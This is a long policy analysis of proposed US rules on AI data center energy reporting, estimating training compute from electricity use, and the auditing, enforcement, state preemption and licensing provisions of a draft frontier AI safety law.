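Markey's second version, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026*, kept the study and the expert group but made the reports compulsory. Every company operating an AI data center with a capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts would report to the EPA each year. The bill lists the energy figures that the EPA's instructions must cover:

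- electricity use and capacity, and the mix of energy sources;
- power from the grid, from generators on site and from backup systems;
- power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use;
- performance per watt, reuse of waste energy, and carbon intensity "per task".

Operators would also report on water, pollution, noise, light and electronic waste. The EPA would publish the reports online, leaving out trade secrets and confidential business information.

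That exception could let companies withhold much of the report. It borrows a Freedom of Information Act exemption that the Supreme Court read broadly in 2019. A company no longer has to prove that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm, and many operators already keep their electricity use private. Tyson Slocum of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted by Senator Markey's office (2026), complained that communities cannot judge a proposed data center when developers "lock all the detail behind non-disclosures". The bill would help those communities much more if it barred operators from ever withholding a few specific figures, such as yearly electricity use and peak demand.

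The penalty is also weak. The EPA could fine an operator that filed nothing for six months after the due date. The fine would depend on the size of the operator's facilities and the length of the delay. For a thin or careless report, the agency could only seek "corrective action". The bill gives the EPA one year to finish its study but sets no deadline for the reporting instructions, which operators would need in order to know what to file.

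Markey introduced the 2026 bill on June 9 with four other Democrats, and the Senate referred it to committee. It will lapse in January with the other unfinished bills.

### What the government has begun to collect

The first compulsory reports will probably come from utilities. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a large law on permits for energy and infrastructure projects (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026). Utilities will have to report their electricity sales to data centers separately, according to a Senate fact sheet cited in Edwards's *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (2026). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, will collect these figures by revising a form that utilities already file, as the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 explains in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026). Senator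 Martin Heinrich, who cosponsored Markey's 2024 bill on voluntary reporting, was one of the law's four authors.

Utilities' figures should be reliable because they come from meters and billing records, but they cover only the electricity the utilities sell. A data center that runs on its own gas turbines could use 100 megawatts and appear in the figures as a small customer. A utility also has no reason to know whether a customer is training a frontier model or storing files.

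The EIA also plans to collect data from data centers directly. In March 2026 it started three voluntary pilot studies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies there and asked each for figures on at least one data center, including its energy sources, servers and cooling. The day the pilots started, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley urged the agency to make yearly reporting mandatory. In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they called the information "essential" for planning the grid. In its April 9 reply, also published by Warren, the agency explained that its clearance for the pilots required them to be voluntary. Senator Warren's office announced in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that a compulsory survey would follow.

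The EIA proposed that national survey, Form EIA-872, on November 27. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the form would go to every data center whose computers have a design capacity of at least 1 megawatt. The agency expects 1,400 responses a year, taking 12,200 hours in total, or less than nine hours each. Despite the April announcement, the notice does not state whether companies must answer. It also does not list the questions. Comments are due by January 26, 2027.

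The EIA would publish only combined figures. These would be enough for a national forecast, but a town could not use them to find out how much energy a nearby data center uses.

Grid authorities want information about individual sites. In July, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, proposed a registry of large electricity users and a plan that could cut their power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since approved a requirement that utilities report users of 50 megawatts or more to a large-load registry, according to 商傳媒.

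| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who reports | Which sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's 2024 bill | Lapsed | Volunteers | Any |
| Markey's 2026 bill | In committee | Data center operators | AI data centers above 50 megawatts |
| Permitting law | Signed December 3 | Utilities | Data centers that buy their electricity |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed | Data centers | 1 megawatt or more |
| Large-load registry | Approved | Utilities | 50 megawatts or more |

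Other bills set different thresholds. The Clean Cloud Act, a House bill from November 2025, would make data centers and their utilities report on sites with more than 100 kilowatts of computing equipment, one five-hundredth of Markey's threshold, according to the summary on congress.wiki (2025). A Senate version would add the reporting requirement to the Clean Air Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. Another proposal, printed in the Congressional Record, would require operators to report to federal officials on sites with a peak demand of 25 megawatts or more, but only where the state had no program to collect the data.

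A low threshold suits a census, because thousands of small sites together use a lot of electricity, but it would be a poor way to find frontier developers, whose sites are among the largest.

### A building, a training run, a model or an answer

An energy figure means little unless the reader knows what it covers. Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier sections, could report the electricity used to run a data center for a year, to complete one training run, to develop and operate a model from first experiment to retirement, or to answer one customer query.

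| Unit | AI regulator | Grid planner | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | Where large runs could take place | Most useful, if it includes peak demand | Little about any product |
| Training run | A rough check on training compute | A temporary load at a known place | Little, unless spread over later use |
| Model's lifetime | How much computing went into research and use | Little, because the work may be spread over many sites | The full footprint of a product |
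| Single answer | Almost nothing about how the developer trained the model | Little without the number of answers | A way to compare products, if the tasks match |

Grid planners need to know when a site uses electricity as well as how much. A data center that draws a steady 13.4 megawatts uses about 117 gigawatt-hours in a year. One that draws 54 megawatts for 90 days and then shuts down uses about the same amount but needs four times the capacity from the grid.

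Power use can also change within seconds. Meta's engineers wrote in 2024 that a data center's demand can swing by tens of megawatts when tens of thousands of chips pause together during training, for instance to save the model's progress. A yearly total would not show these swings.

For a buyer, the energy per answer is more useful, but an average can mislead. Suppose 99 of every 100 requests to Tamarack's model are short questions that use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other is a long programming job that uses 120 watt-hours. The median is 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is 1.44, six times as much. The median suits a hospital that wants quick summaries, but an engineering firm whose agents write code all night would badly underestimate its footprint by using it. Markey's 2026 bill calls for carbon intensity "per task" without defining a task, so the EPA would have to decide what counts as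 one.

A lifetime figure for energy per answer has to divide the training energy among all the answers a model gives. If Tamarack used 117 gigawatt-hours for training and then answered a billion questions a day for a year, training would add about 0.32 watt-hours to each answer, more than the 0.24 watt-hours needed to produce the answer itself. If customers stopped using the model after a month, the training share would be about 12 times as large. A developer can report training energy at release, but it can only estimate the lifetime figure because nobody knows then how long customers will use the model.

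### From operations to gigawatt-hours

The number of operations in a training run gives an estimate of its energy use:

**energy = compute ÷ (chip speed × utilization) × power per chip × PUE**

Utilization is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in practice, so the division gives the total time the chips must work. Multiplying that time by the power per chip gives the electricity the computers use, and the PUE accounts for cooling and losses in the building's electrical equipment.

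Take a threshold-size run of 10^26 operations on H100 chips, at 10^15 operations per second and 40 percent utilization:

1. 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
2. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the computers use about 97 gigawatt-hours.
3. With a PUE of 1.2, the data center uses about 117 gigawatt-hours.

The run would use about as much electricity as 11,000 American homes use in a year. If it lasts 90 days, it needs about 32,000 chips and an average of 54 megawatts.

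An H100 chip uses at most 0.7 kilowatts. The other 0.7 covers its share of the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment around it. Nvidia's own server with eight H100s can draw 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip, not counting the switches that connect it to other servers. A company that counted only the chips could use correct numbers throughout and still report about 49 gigawatt-hours for the same run, less than half the full figure.

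Newer chips change the result again. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, which reached customers in 2025, perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at the same numerical precision. They work twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, which some developers use for much of their training. A rack of 72 chips draws roughly 140 kilowatts, or 1.9 kilowatts per chip. The table still uses 40 percent utilization and a PUE of 1.2.

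| 10^26 operations | H100, 16-bit | Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit | Blackwell Ultra, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 69 million | 28 million | 14 million |
| Electricity | 117 gigawatt-hours | 63 gigawatt-hours | 32 gigawatt-hours |
| Average power over 90 days | 54 megawatts | 29 megawatts | 15 megawatts |

A data center built for this run with H100s would just exceed the 50-megawatt threshold in Markey's 2026 bill. One with Blackwell Ultra chips would fall well below it, so a developer could train a model above the 10^26 threshold at a site that never had to report. The leading companies build much larger sites, but the power needed for a run of this size will fall further below the reporting threshold as chips improve. A company with older chips could also avoid reporting by choosing a smaller site and spreading the run over six months.

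PUE can also mislead, because it can rise when a site cuts its energy use. Suppose a site's computers use 100 megawatts and everything else uses 20, for a PUE of 1.2. The operator installs more efficient computers that use 80 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment fall to 18. The site now uses 98 megawatts instead of 120, but its PUE has risen to about 1.23, so a regulator who rewarded a low PUE would penalize the improvement.

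### What companies have measured

Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, a peak power of 700 watts per chip, and 8,930 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the emissions of the local grids. It also reported an emissions figure of zero, because it buys enough renewable energy to match its electricity use.

Multiplying the chip-hours by peak power gives about 21.6 gigawatt-hours. Meta adjusted for the building's overhead but counted only the graphics chips, not the rest of each server. Under the assumptions used above (1.4 kilowatts and a PUE of 1.2), the same run would use about 52 gigawatt-hours. Meta estimated energy use from the chips' rated power instead of metering it. Chips seldom run at full power all the time, so this part of the estimate was probably a little high, though not by enough to offset the omitted equipment.

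Google measured its own machines for a study published in August 2025. It found that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps that May used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity:

- 0.14 for the AI chips;
- 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory;
- 0.02 for idle machines kept ready for busy periods;
- 0.02 for cooling and other overhead.

Google calculated that a narrower method, which counts only active AI chips, would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The study left out training, the customer's device, the internet connection, and requests for images or video. Google also reported that the energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, so any such figure is a poor guide to the next year's model. A figure for a text prompt in May 2025 is also of little use in estimating the energy used by an agent that works for hours.

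Two months earlier, Altman had written in a blog post that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He did not explain how he got the figure. It is hard to compare with Google's because it is an average rather than a median, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it covers idle machines or cooling.

The French company Mistral came closer to a lifetime figure in July 2025, when it estimated that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months had emitted 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. But a grid planner could do little with that number, because emissions depend on the local power supply as well as on the amount of electricity used.

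More recent figures mostly cover whole buildings or the whole country. *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* cites an Energy Department finding that data centers used about 4.4 percent of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7 and 12 percent by 2028. In June, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) updated the national estimates for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They used data from three market research firms and asked manufacturers and data center owners to comment on their assumptions. Voltgrid News reports that a separate study put the electricity use of the largest American data centers, known as hyperscale, at 82 terawatt-hours.

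The EIA justifies its survey by saying that no source comprehensively measures the electricity data centers use. According to ARI's *Information is Power* (2026), Congress created the agency's forerunner in 1976, when the country faced restricted energy supplies. The government again lacks adequate figures, though the concern is now demand.

### Shared buildings, failed runs and rented chips

Companies can fairly object that a building's electricity meter does not show which model used the power, because a data center may train one model, answer questions with three others and run a bank's payroll at the same time.

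An operator can divide the total but needs a rule for doing so. Suppose a data center uses 300 gigawatt-hours in a year: 97 for the computers running Tamarack's training, 103 for other customers' work, 50 for idle machines, and 50 for cooling and other overhead. Adding a share of the overhead in proportion to its computers' use brings Tamarack's run to about 116 gigawatt-hours. Adding a share of the idle machines as well brings it to about 146. Both rules are defensible, and Google's study used the second kind. A reporting law should specify one so that companies cannot choose the lower number.

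Failed experiments raise a similar problem. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for training its V3 model and said clearly that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Many readers still took the resulting figure of about $5.6 million as the full cost of creating the model. The omitted part can be large. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models.

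Experiments often serve several models, so assigning their energy use to one model would be partly arbitrary. A developer could instead report the energy used by each model's final training run and one yearly total for all other research. The yearly total would also be useful to a safety regulator, since a sudden jump might mean the developer had started a major project it had not yet announced.

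If Tamarack rents its chips, Markey's 2026 bill would probably require the company it rents from to report the energy use, because the bill covers the company that "operates" the data center. That operator knows how much electricity the building uses but may not know what its customers are training, while Tamarack knows how many chip-hours it used but may never see an electricity bill, so calculating a model's energy use would require information from both. A law could require operators to give large customers figures for their metered electricity and their share of the overhead, and require developers to include both figures in a report on each covered model. Officials would then have to avoid counting the same electricity twice in the national total.

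These energy disclosure requirements would not cover a training run in another country unless the law applied to the developer as well as the site. If Tamarack trained its model in Norway, the forms for American data centers would not include the energy used.

A workable report on Tamarack's run could still fit on one page. The entries below are invented and use the H100 example.

| Item | Tamarack's entry |
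|---|---|
| Period | August 3 to October 31 |
| Hardware | 32,150 H100 chips, rented at one site |
| Chip-hours | 69.4 million |
| Electricity at the servers | 97 gigawatt-hours, from the landlord's meters |
| PUE during the run | 1.2, measured by the landlord |
| Total for the run | 117 gigawatt-hours, with no share of idle machines |
| Highest demand in any hour | 58 megawatts |
| Source | 90 percent grid, 10 percent gas turbines on site |
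| All other research that year | 140 gigawatt-hours |

### Checking a compute filing against the meter

Developers also worry that a report like this would tell rivals how much computing they had used. It would, roughly, and for the same reason an official could use it to check what a developer had declared. The formula works in reverse:

**compute = energy × chip speed × utilization ÷ (power per chip × PUE)**

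An official who knew only that Tamarack's run took 117 gigawatt-hours on H100s could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations. Utilization could plausibly be 30 to 50 percent, power 1.1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip, and PUE 1.1 to 1.4. Across those ranges, the estimate runs from 6 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 operations. Those limits require all three values to be at extremes that shift the estimate in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, a more realistic range is about 7 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26, which still includes the threshold.

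If the landlord's meters give the power per chip and the PUE, only utilization remains uncertain, and the range narrows to between 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. Tamarack could also supply its measured utilization, but then the official would be relying on the company whose filing needs checking.

Utilization varies more between real runs than this example suggests. Meta reported utilization of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B. For Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, it reported 5 million H100 chip-hours. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, and Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 4.1 × 10^24 operations, which implies a utilization of only about 23 percent. An official who assumed 40 percent would have estimated 7.2 × 10^24 operations, about 75 percent too high.

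The type of chip matters even more. If utilization stayed at 40 percent, the same 117 gigawatt-hours would allow about 1.8 × 10^26 operations on Blackwell Ultra chips with 16-bit numbers, and 3.7 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. An energy figure is therefore almost useless for estimating the number of operations unless the disclosure also gives the hardware and the number format.

With those details, officials could use electricity records to detect a large lie. If Tamarack declared 3 × 10^25 operations for its 117-gigawatt-hour H100 run, its utilization would have been only 12 percent, and an official could reasonably ask why. But a false claim of 9 × 10^25 would pass unnoticed. Officials could also use the records to rule out a run. A site with only H100s that used 30 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have completed a 10^26-operation run there, even with the most favorable assumptions above.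 Chip-hours are a better check than electricity when officials can get them, because they avoid the uncertainty about power and cooling. Electricity records are useful mainly because the meter usually belongs to someone other than the developer.

How much a rival would learn depends on what the government publishes. A yearly total for a shared building would tell a rival little about any one model, and outsiders can already estimate a site's capacity from building permits and satellite pictures of its cooling equipment. A rival would learn much more from the figures for a single run, especially alongside the chip type and dates. A sensible law would require the government to publish each building's yearly use and peak demand but keep the figures for individual runs confidential. Meta published its chip-hours voluntarily, so developers do not always keep this information secret.

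An AI regulator could not use the EIA's new survey to compare electricity use with declared compute, even if every data center answered it. The EIA would collect the answers under a 2018 law on confidential statistics, which bars it from giving a company's figures to a regulator for enforcement without the company's consent. The AI regulator would need its own legal power to ask for meter readings, preferably monthly ones, since a yearly total could combine a 90-day training run with nine months of answering customers' questions.

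## Who checks the filings and who enforces the rules

Electricity meter readings can reveal that a compute filing is badly false, but inspectors have to go into the company to check a developer's claims that it guards its model weights well and reports its tests honestly. Under the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, private firms would do most of the checking, and federal and state attorneys general would take violators to court.

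### Following a framework and having a good one

The private firms would have two separate jobs. In a compliance audit, a firm checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. In an adequacy assessment, a firm judges whether the framework and the way the company carries it out reduce the risk enough.

Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier sections, set its limit at 10 points of extra help for novices planning a biological weapon. If its framework had allowed 40, a model that might add 11 points would comply easily, and an honest auditor would have to report that it complied. An adequacy assessor should object to the 40-point limit itself.

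| July text of the U.S. House of Representatives | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who does it | Any competent third party, if neither side has a financial interest in the other | A firm that the under secretary for AI security has licensed |
| Payment | Cannot depend on the result | Left to federal rules on conflicts of interest |
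| Who sees the report first | The developer | The developer and the under secretary, at the same time |

Auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, though the developer could restrict note-taking and make them read documents on its premises. The attorney general, who would have to bring any federal case, would be entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit but could demand the unredacted adequacy assessment.

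An assessment depends on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest assessors could apply this test and reach opposite conclusions, even though Fathom, a group that supports the bill, praises it for setting "one public standard" for developers and assessors alike. Suppose both see a 1 in 100 chance that a model causes a $1 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $10 billion. An assessor who expects $200 billion in benefits would pass the model, while one who expects $5 billion would fail it. An auditor could not check either estimate by looking it up. The under secretary must write minimum requirements for assessments, which could narrow the disagreement.

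### One adverse finding, day by day

Suppose Tamarack has grown into a very large developer, and its assessor finds that the filter blocking questions about weapons doesn't run on one of Tamarack's business products.

- **June 1:** The assessor sends its report to Tamarack and the under secretary simultaneously.
- **June 15:** Tamarack must give the assessor a written account of what it has done or intends to do (14 days).
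- **June 22:** The assessor must return a signed opinion on whether that is adequate (7 days).
- **July 1:** Tamarack must file its official response with the under secretary, including the assessor's opinion. It must also publish a summary of the report and a redacted copy (30 days from the report).

The under secretary would therefore know about the broken filter on June 1 but might not learn what the assessor thinks of the repair until a month later. Tamarack could keep selling the product in the meantime. If the assessor concludes that the fault poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who can consider an emergency order.

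Assessors would also have to report problems that arise between regular reports. If Tamarack repaired the filter and a new model version broke it again in September, the assessor would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that the filter was broken. Officials could order an extra assessment at any time.

If Tamarack declines to fix the filter, the consequences are much less clear. The act would fine it for missing a deadline or misrepresenting something important in its response, but apparently not for truthfully answering that it intends to do nothing. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, found the same weakness in the June draft, under which a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the advice. The July bill tells the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but breaking those rules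 is not on the section's list of finable violations. Bullock also notes that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read their powers broadly.

The blocking power in Representative Trahan's November 2026 version would give officials a stronger way to respond to an adverse finding. Without binding safety standards to apply, they would probably rely heavily on the assessor's judgment, so the quality and independence of the assessors would matter even more than under the July text.

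Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late unless companies make records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. The July bill requires very large developers and their assessors to keep each report and its supporting material for five years, but it has no general requirement that companies record safety decisions as they make them. Even the five-year rule may lack a penalty, because of what appears to be a numbering mistake. The list of finable violations omits subsection (l), which covers records, and includes subsection (k), which only lets state attorneys general ask for reports.

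### Who picks and pays the assessor

Tamarack would choose its own assessor from the licensed firms and presumably pay it. Bullock says of the Illinois law, which also has developers pay their auditors, that auditors can end up competing to cause their customers the least trouble. The federal market would be tiny, since only a handful of companies would be very large. An assessor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if it annoyed one into leaving.

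The bill's main protection is the license. An applicant has to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if:

- the plan was materially misleading, or the firm departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- the firm lost its independence or failed to meet its other duties;
- its methods became obsolete;
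- models it had verified turned out not to have adequate protection.

An assessor can avoid the last of these if it identified the failure and recommended an adequate repair that the developer didn't make. That gives assessors a good reason to report problems in writing. It may also tempt them to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

Fathom argues that competing assessors can improve their methods over time, rather than follow one set by Congress in law, and that the government can remove assessors whose work fails. This system would work better with ten firms than with three. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, the number of large firms able to audit the biggest companies fell from five to four, and regulators have worried about losing another ever since. An under secretary with only three licensed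 assessors might hesitate to revoke a license for the same reason. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on the size of this market and the firms' independence.

Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed assessors, because the bill gives them immunity for losses from a catastrophe. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by an assessor's willful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from a 2005 law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. If a carelessly assessed model shut down a power grid and did $5 billion in damage without hurting anyone, the grid's owners could not sue the assessor.

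The immunity exists because a single claim of that size would bankrupt a small evaluation firm, and few firms might take the work without protection. But Bullock thought that in Illinois, only the uncertain threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors. The July bill protects assessors from most suits and sets no fine for an assessor that knowingly misstates its findings, so licensing and general criminal law are nearly the only checks on assessors' honesty.

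A more direct remedy would be to have someone other than the developer choose the assessor. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to factories, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the standard than auditors whom the factories chose and paid. The FRONTIER Act's registration fees could be a model for such a fund. Rechecking would be more difficult for AI, though, because judging a safety framework is far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney.

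The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators don't depend on a developer for their income, but they can face political pressure. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI center, a supposedly independent division, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### The access evaluators have now

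Today, outside evaluators get whatever access a developer agrees to. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

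These terms are better than relying on a company's own word, and the evaluators can look into subjects that no statute mentions. Still, Anthropic was able to redact much of METR's evidence in November. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could still hide such evidence from the public, but the under secretary and the attorney general could read the full assessment. If they or a participating state attorney general thought a redaction was too broad, the under secretary would have 30 days to review it. The assessor would also have to disclose any material limits on its access.

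A legal right of access matters most when a company no longer wants to cooperate. A company that regrets a voluntary agreement can offer less access next time, but one with a legal duty to provide it would risk a fine for each day it refused a licensed assessor's reasonable request. The six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by December 31 face no comparable penalty.

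### What a fine would cost

Most violations of the FRONTIER Act's reporting, audit and assessment rules carry a maximum penalty of $1 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. If Tamarack withheld records from its assessor for 30 days, the most it could owe is:

**30 × $1 million = $30 million**

How much that hurts depends on the company. The act's two revenue thresholds cover 36 months, or 12 quarters, so a developer that just passes them with steady sales would earn one-twelfth of the total each quarter. Anthropic's securities filing reports its revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

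| Developer | Revenue in a quarter | $30 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Just large ($50 million over 36 months) | $4.2 million | About 720 percent |
| Just very large ($5 billion over 36 months) | $417 million | About 7 percent |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | About 0.2 percent |

The first company could probably pay, since it must have spent at least $1 billion on AI to count as large. But the fine would be more than seven times its quarterly sales, while Anthropic would earn that much in about four hours. A penalty set as a percentage of revenue would treat big companies more evenly, but a laboratory with no sales would owe very little, so the law would also need a fixed minimum.

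Courts can add up separate violations, so a company that also missed its audit and published a false report could owe three times the fine for a single violation. Courts can also order a company to comply, which probably deters the richest developers more than the fines do. Breaking an emergency order carries much larger fines, up to $10 million a day, and willful violations can lead to prison.

### Federal and state attorneys general

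The under secretary would read the filings but could not fine anyone. Only the U.S. attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could sue a developer for penalties or a court order. States that opt in would also receive incident reports, developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, and the assessors' reports. State involvement would give the public some protection if federal officials lose interest, but it would also spread very sensitive documents among up to 50 state offices.

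States would have less enforcement power than the federal government. A state attorney general must normally notify the federal government before suing, and the U.S. attorney general can join the case. Once the U.S. attorney general sues over the same violations, no state can start its own case, and any existing state case must pause. It can resume only if the federal case is dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A federal administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore file a weak case and stall a strong state case for years. A time limit on the pause would make this tactic less useful.

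The states may also have more staff for the work. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, with special powers to hire experts, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. The July bill gives the job to the new under secretary instead, but it authorizes no general funding and has no hiring provisions. A LessWrong commentary makes this criticism in its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

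Employees will often be the first to know that a company has misled its auditor. The June draft would have protected workers from retaliation for reporting violations of federal AI law, with reinstatement and double back pay as remedies. Bullock considered this protection too narrow because a developer can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

The July bill dropped whistleblower protection altogether. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. This slightly overstates the problem, since members of the public could report serious safety incidents confidentially. But that channel would not cover a doctored audit, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee who used it could still lose their job.

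### Whether federal rules would replace state rules

Congress can override state laws on a subject, which lawyers call preemption. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act want one set of national rules to avoid a patchwork of state laws, Ripon Advance reported. A company that trains one model for the whole country can reasonably want to avoid meeting 50 different standards. So far the problem is mostly hypothetical for frontier safety, because the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, according to Bullock.

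For three years, the June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It left alone laws on how people use AI and laws that apply to everyone. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presents the draft as raising the leading state rules to national standards. Roll Call reported that the office also acknowledged the override would remove AB 2013, the California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

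Bullock expected courts to strike down a good deal more state law by judging laws on their effects rather than their wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because in practice it regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state rule for chatbots could fall if a company could obey it only by training its model differently. Bullock thought Texas's ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be struck down, and some states' child safety rules for chatbots might be too. The greater loss would have been the laws that states could otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become clearer.

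Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. As a compromise, Bullock suggested that Congress replace state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with federal rules on the same subjects and leave everything else alone.

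The July bill comes close to that trade. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors narrowed the override, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. It now covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting, and expressly exempts laws that protect minors. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the override's targets.

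In other respects the July override is harsher or less certain than the June one. It has no three-year limit, so it would last until Congress changed it. It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers, without defining "new". The sponsors clearly mean to displace the three existing laws, but a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new.

The override also protects companies that have no duties under the act, because it covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. Pinyon, the imaginary open-weight developer from the section on coverage, would have no federal duties, and no state could make it disclose or audit its catastrophic risks.

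Timing creates another gap. Suppose the bill had become law unchanged on July 1, 2027. States would have lost their powers in these areas that day, because the override has no starting date of its own. Federal rules would arrive in stages:

- reports on new models immediately;
- a system for reporting incidents by December 28, 2027;
- safety frameworks, and the hiring of compliance auditors, by July 1, 2028;
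- the hiring of licensed assessors a year after the first suitable license, so probably in 2029.

For a year, no law would require a developer to have a safety framework, which California has required since January 2026. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state rule in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

Later proposals would make the federal standard a minimum and let states keep stronger rules. New York could still fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and Illinois could require audits of companies too small to fall under the federal audit requirement. Developers would have to follow several sets of rules, but they can usually satisfy overlapping reporting laws by meeting the earliest deadline and answering the longest list of questions.

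Leaving state rules standing may be a bigger problem politically. It gives Republicans who want to override them much less reason to vote for a bill, and sponsors will need some of their votes in the Senate. Bullock writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support an override, and accepted real federal oversight as part of the bargain with Trahan.

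## Arguments for and against licensing

Under a disclosure law, a developer could pass an honest audit, publish every test result and still release a model it had described as dangerous, and officials would have no way to prevent it. Supporters of licensing want to require developers to persuade the government before releasing a model.

### The case for asking first

Anderljung and colleagues contrast licensing with penalties, which a regulator can impose only after a violation. They point out that American law sometimes requires permission even for research. Anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who hold the deadliest pathogens and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

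Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* opens with a medicine that went on sale without government safety approval. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company tested a new liquid form of a strep throat drug for flavor, appearance and smell, then shipped 633 crates of it. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A disclosure law would not have helped much, because the company could truthfully have reported that the medicine had passed all its tests. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff recovered the remaining 234 gallons, but nobody can recover an AI model's weights once they are published.

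Lawsuits also punish harm after it happens, and they work badly for very large harms. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a model that has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage:

- expected harm to everyone: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion;
- expected loss to the company: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million.

A company with $100 million can't lose more than that, so if it considers only its own money, it will spend at most $100 million to prevent a harm, even when spending up to $10 billion would be justified. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) supported licensing and also proposed making developers liable for disasters that cause more than $100 million in damage, even without proof of carelessness. That would make lawsuits easier to win, but a bankrupt company still couldn't pay.

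Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organization RAND, told Congress in 2023 that the most capable models should not be "freely shared around the world" and should meet security requirements before deployment. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also supported some form of approval that year.

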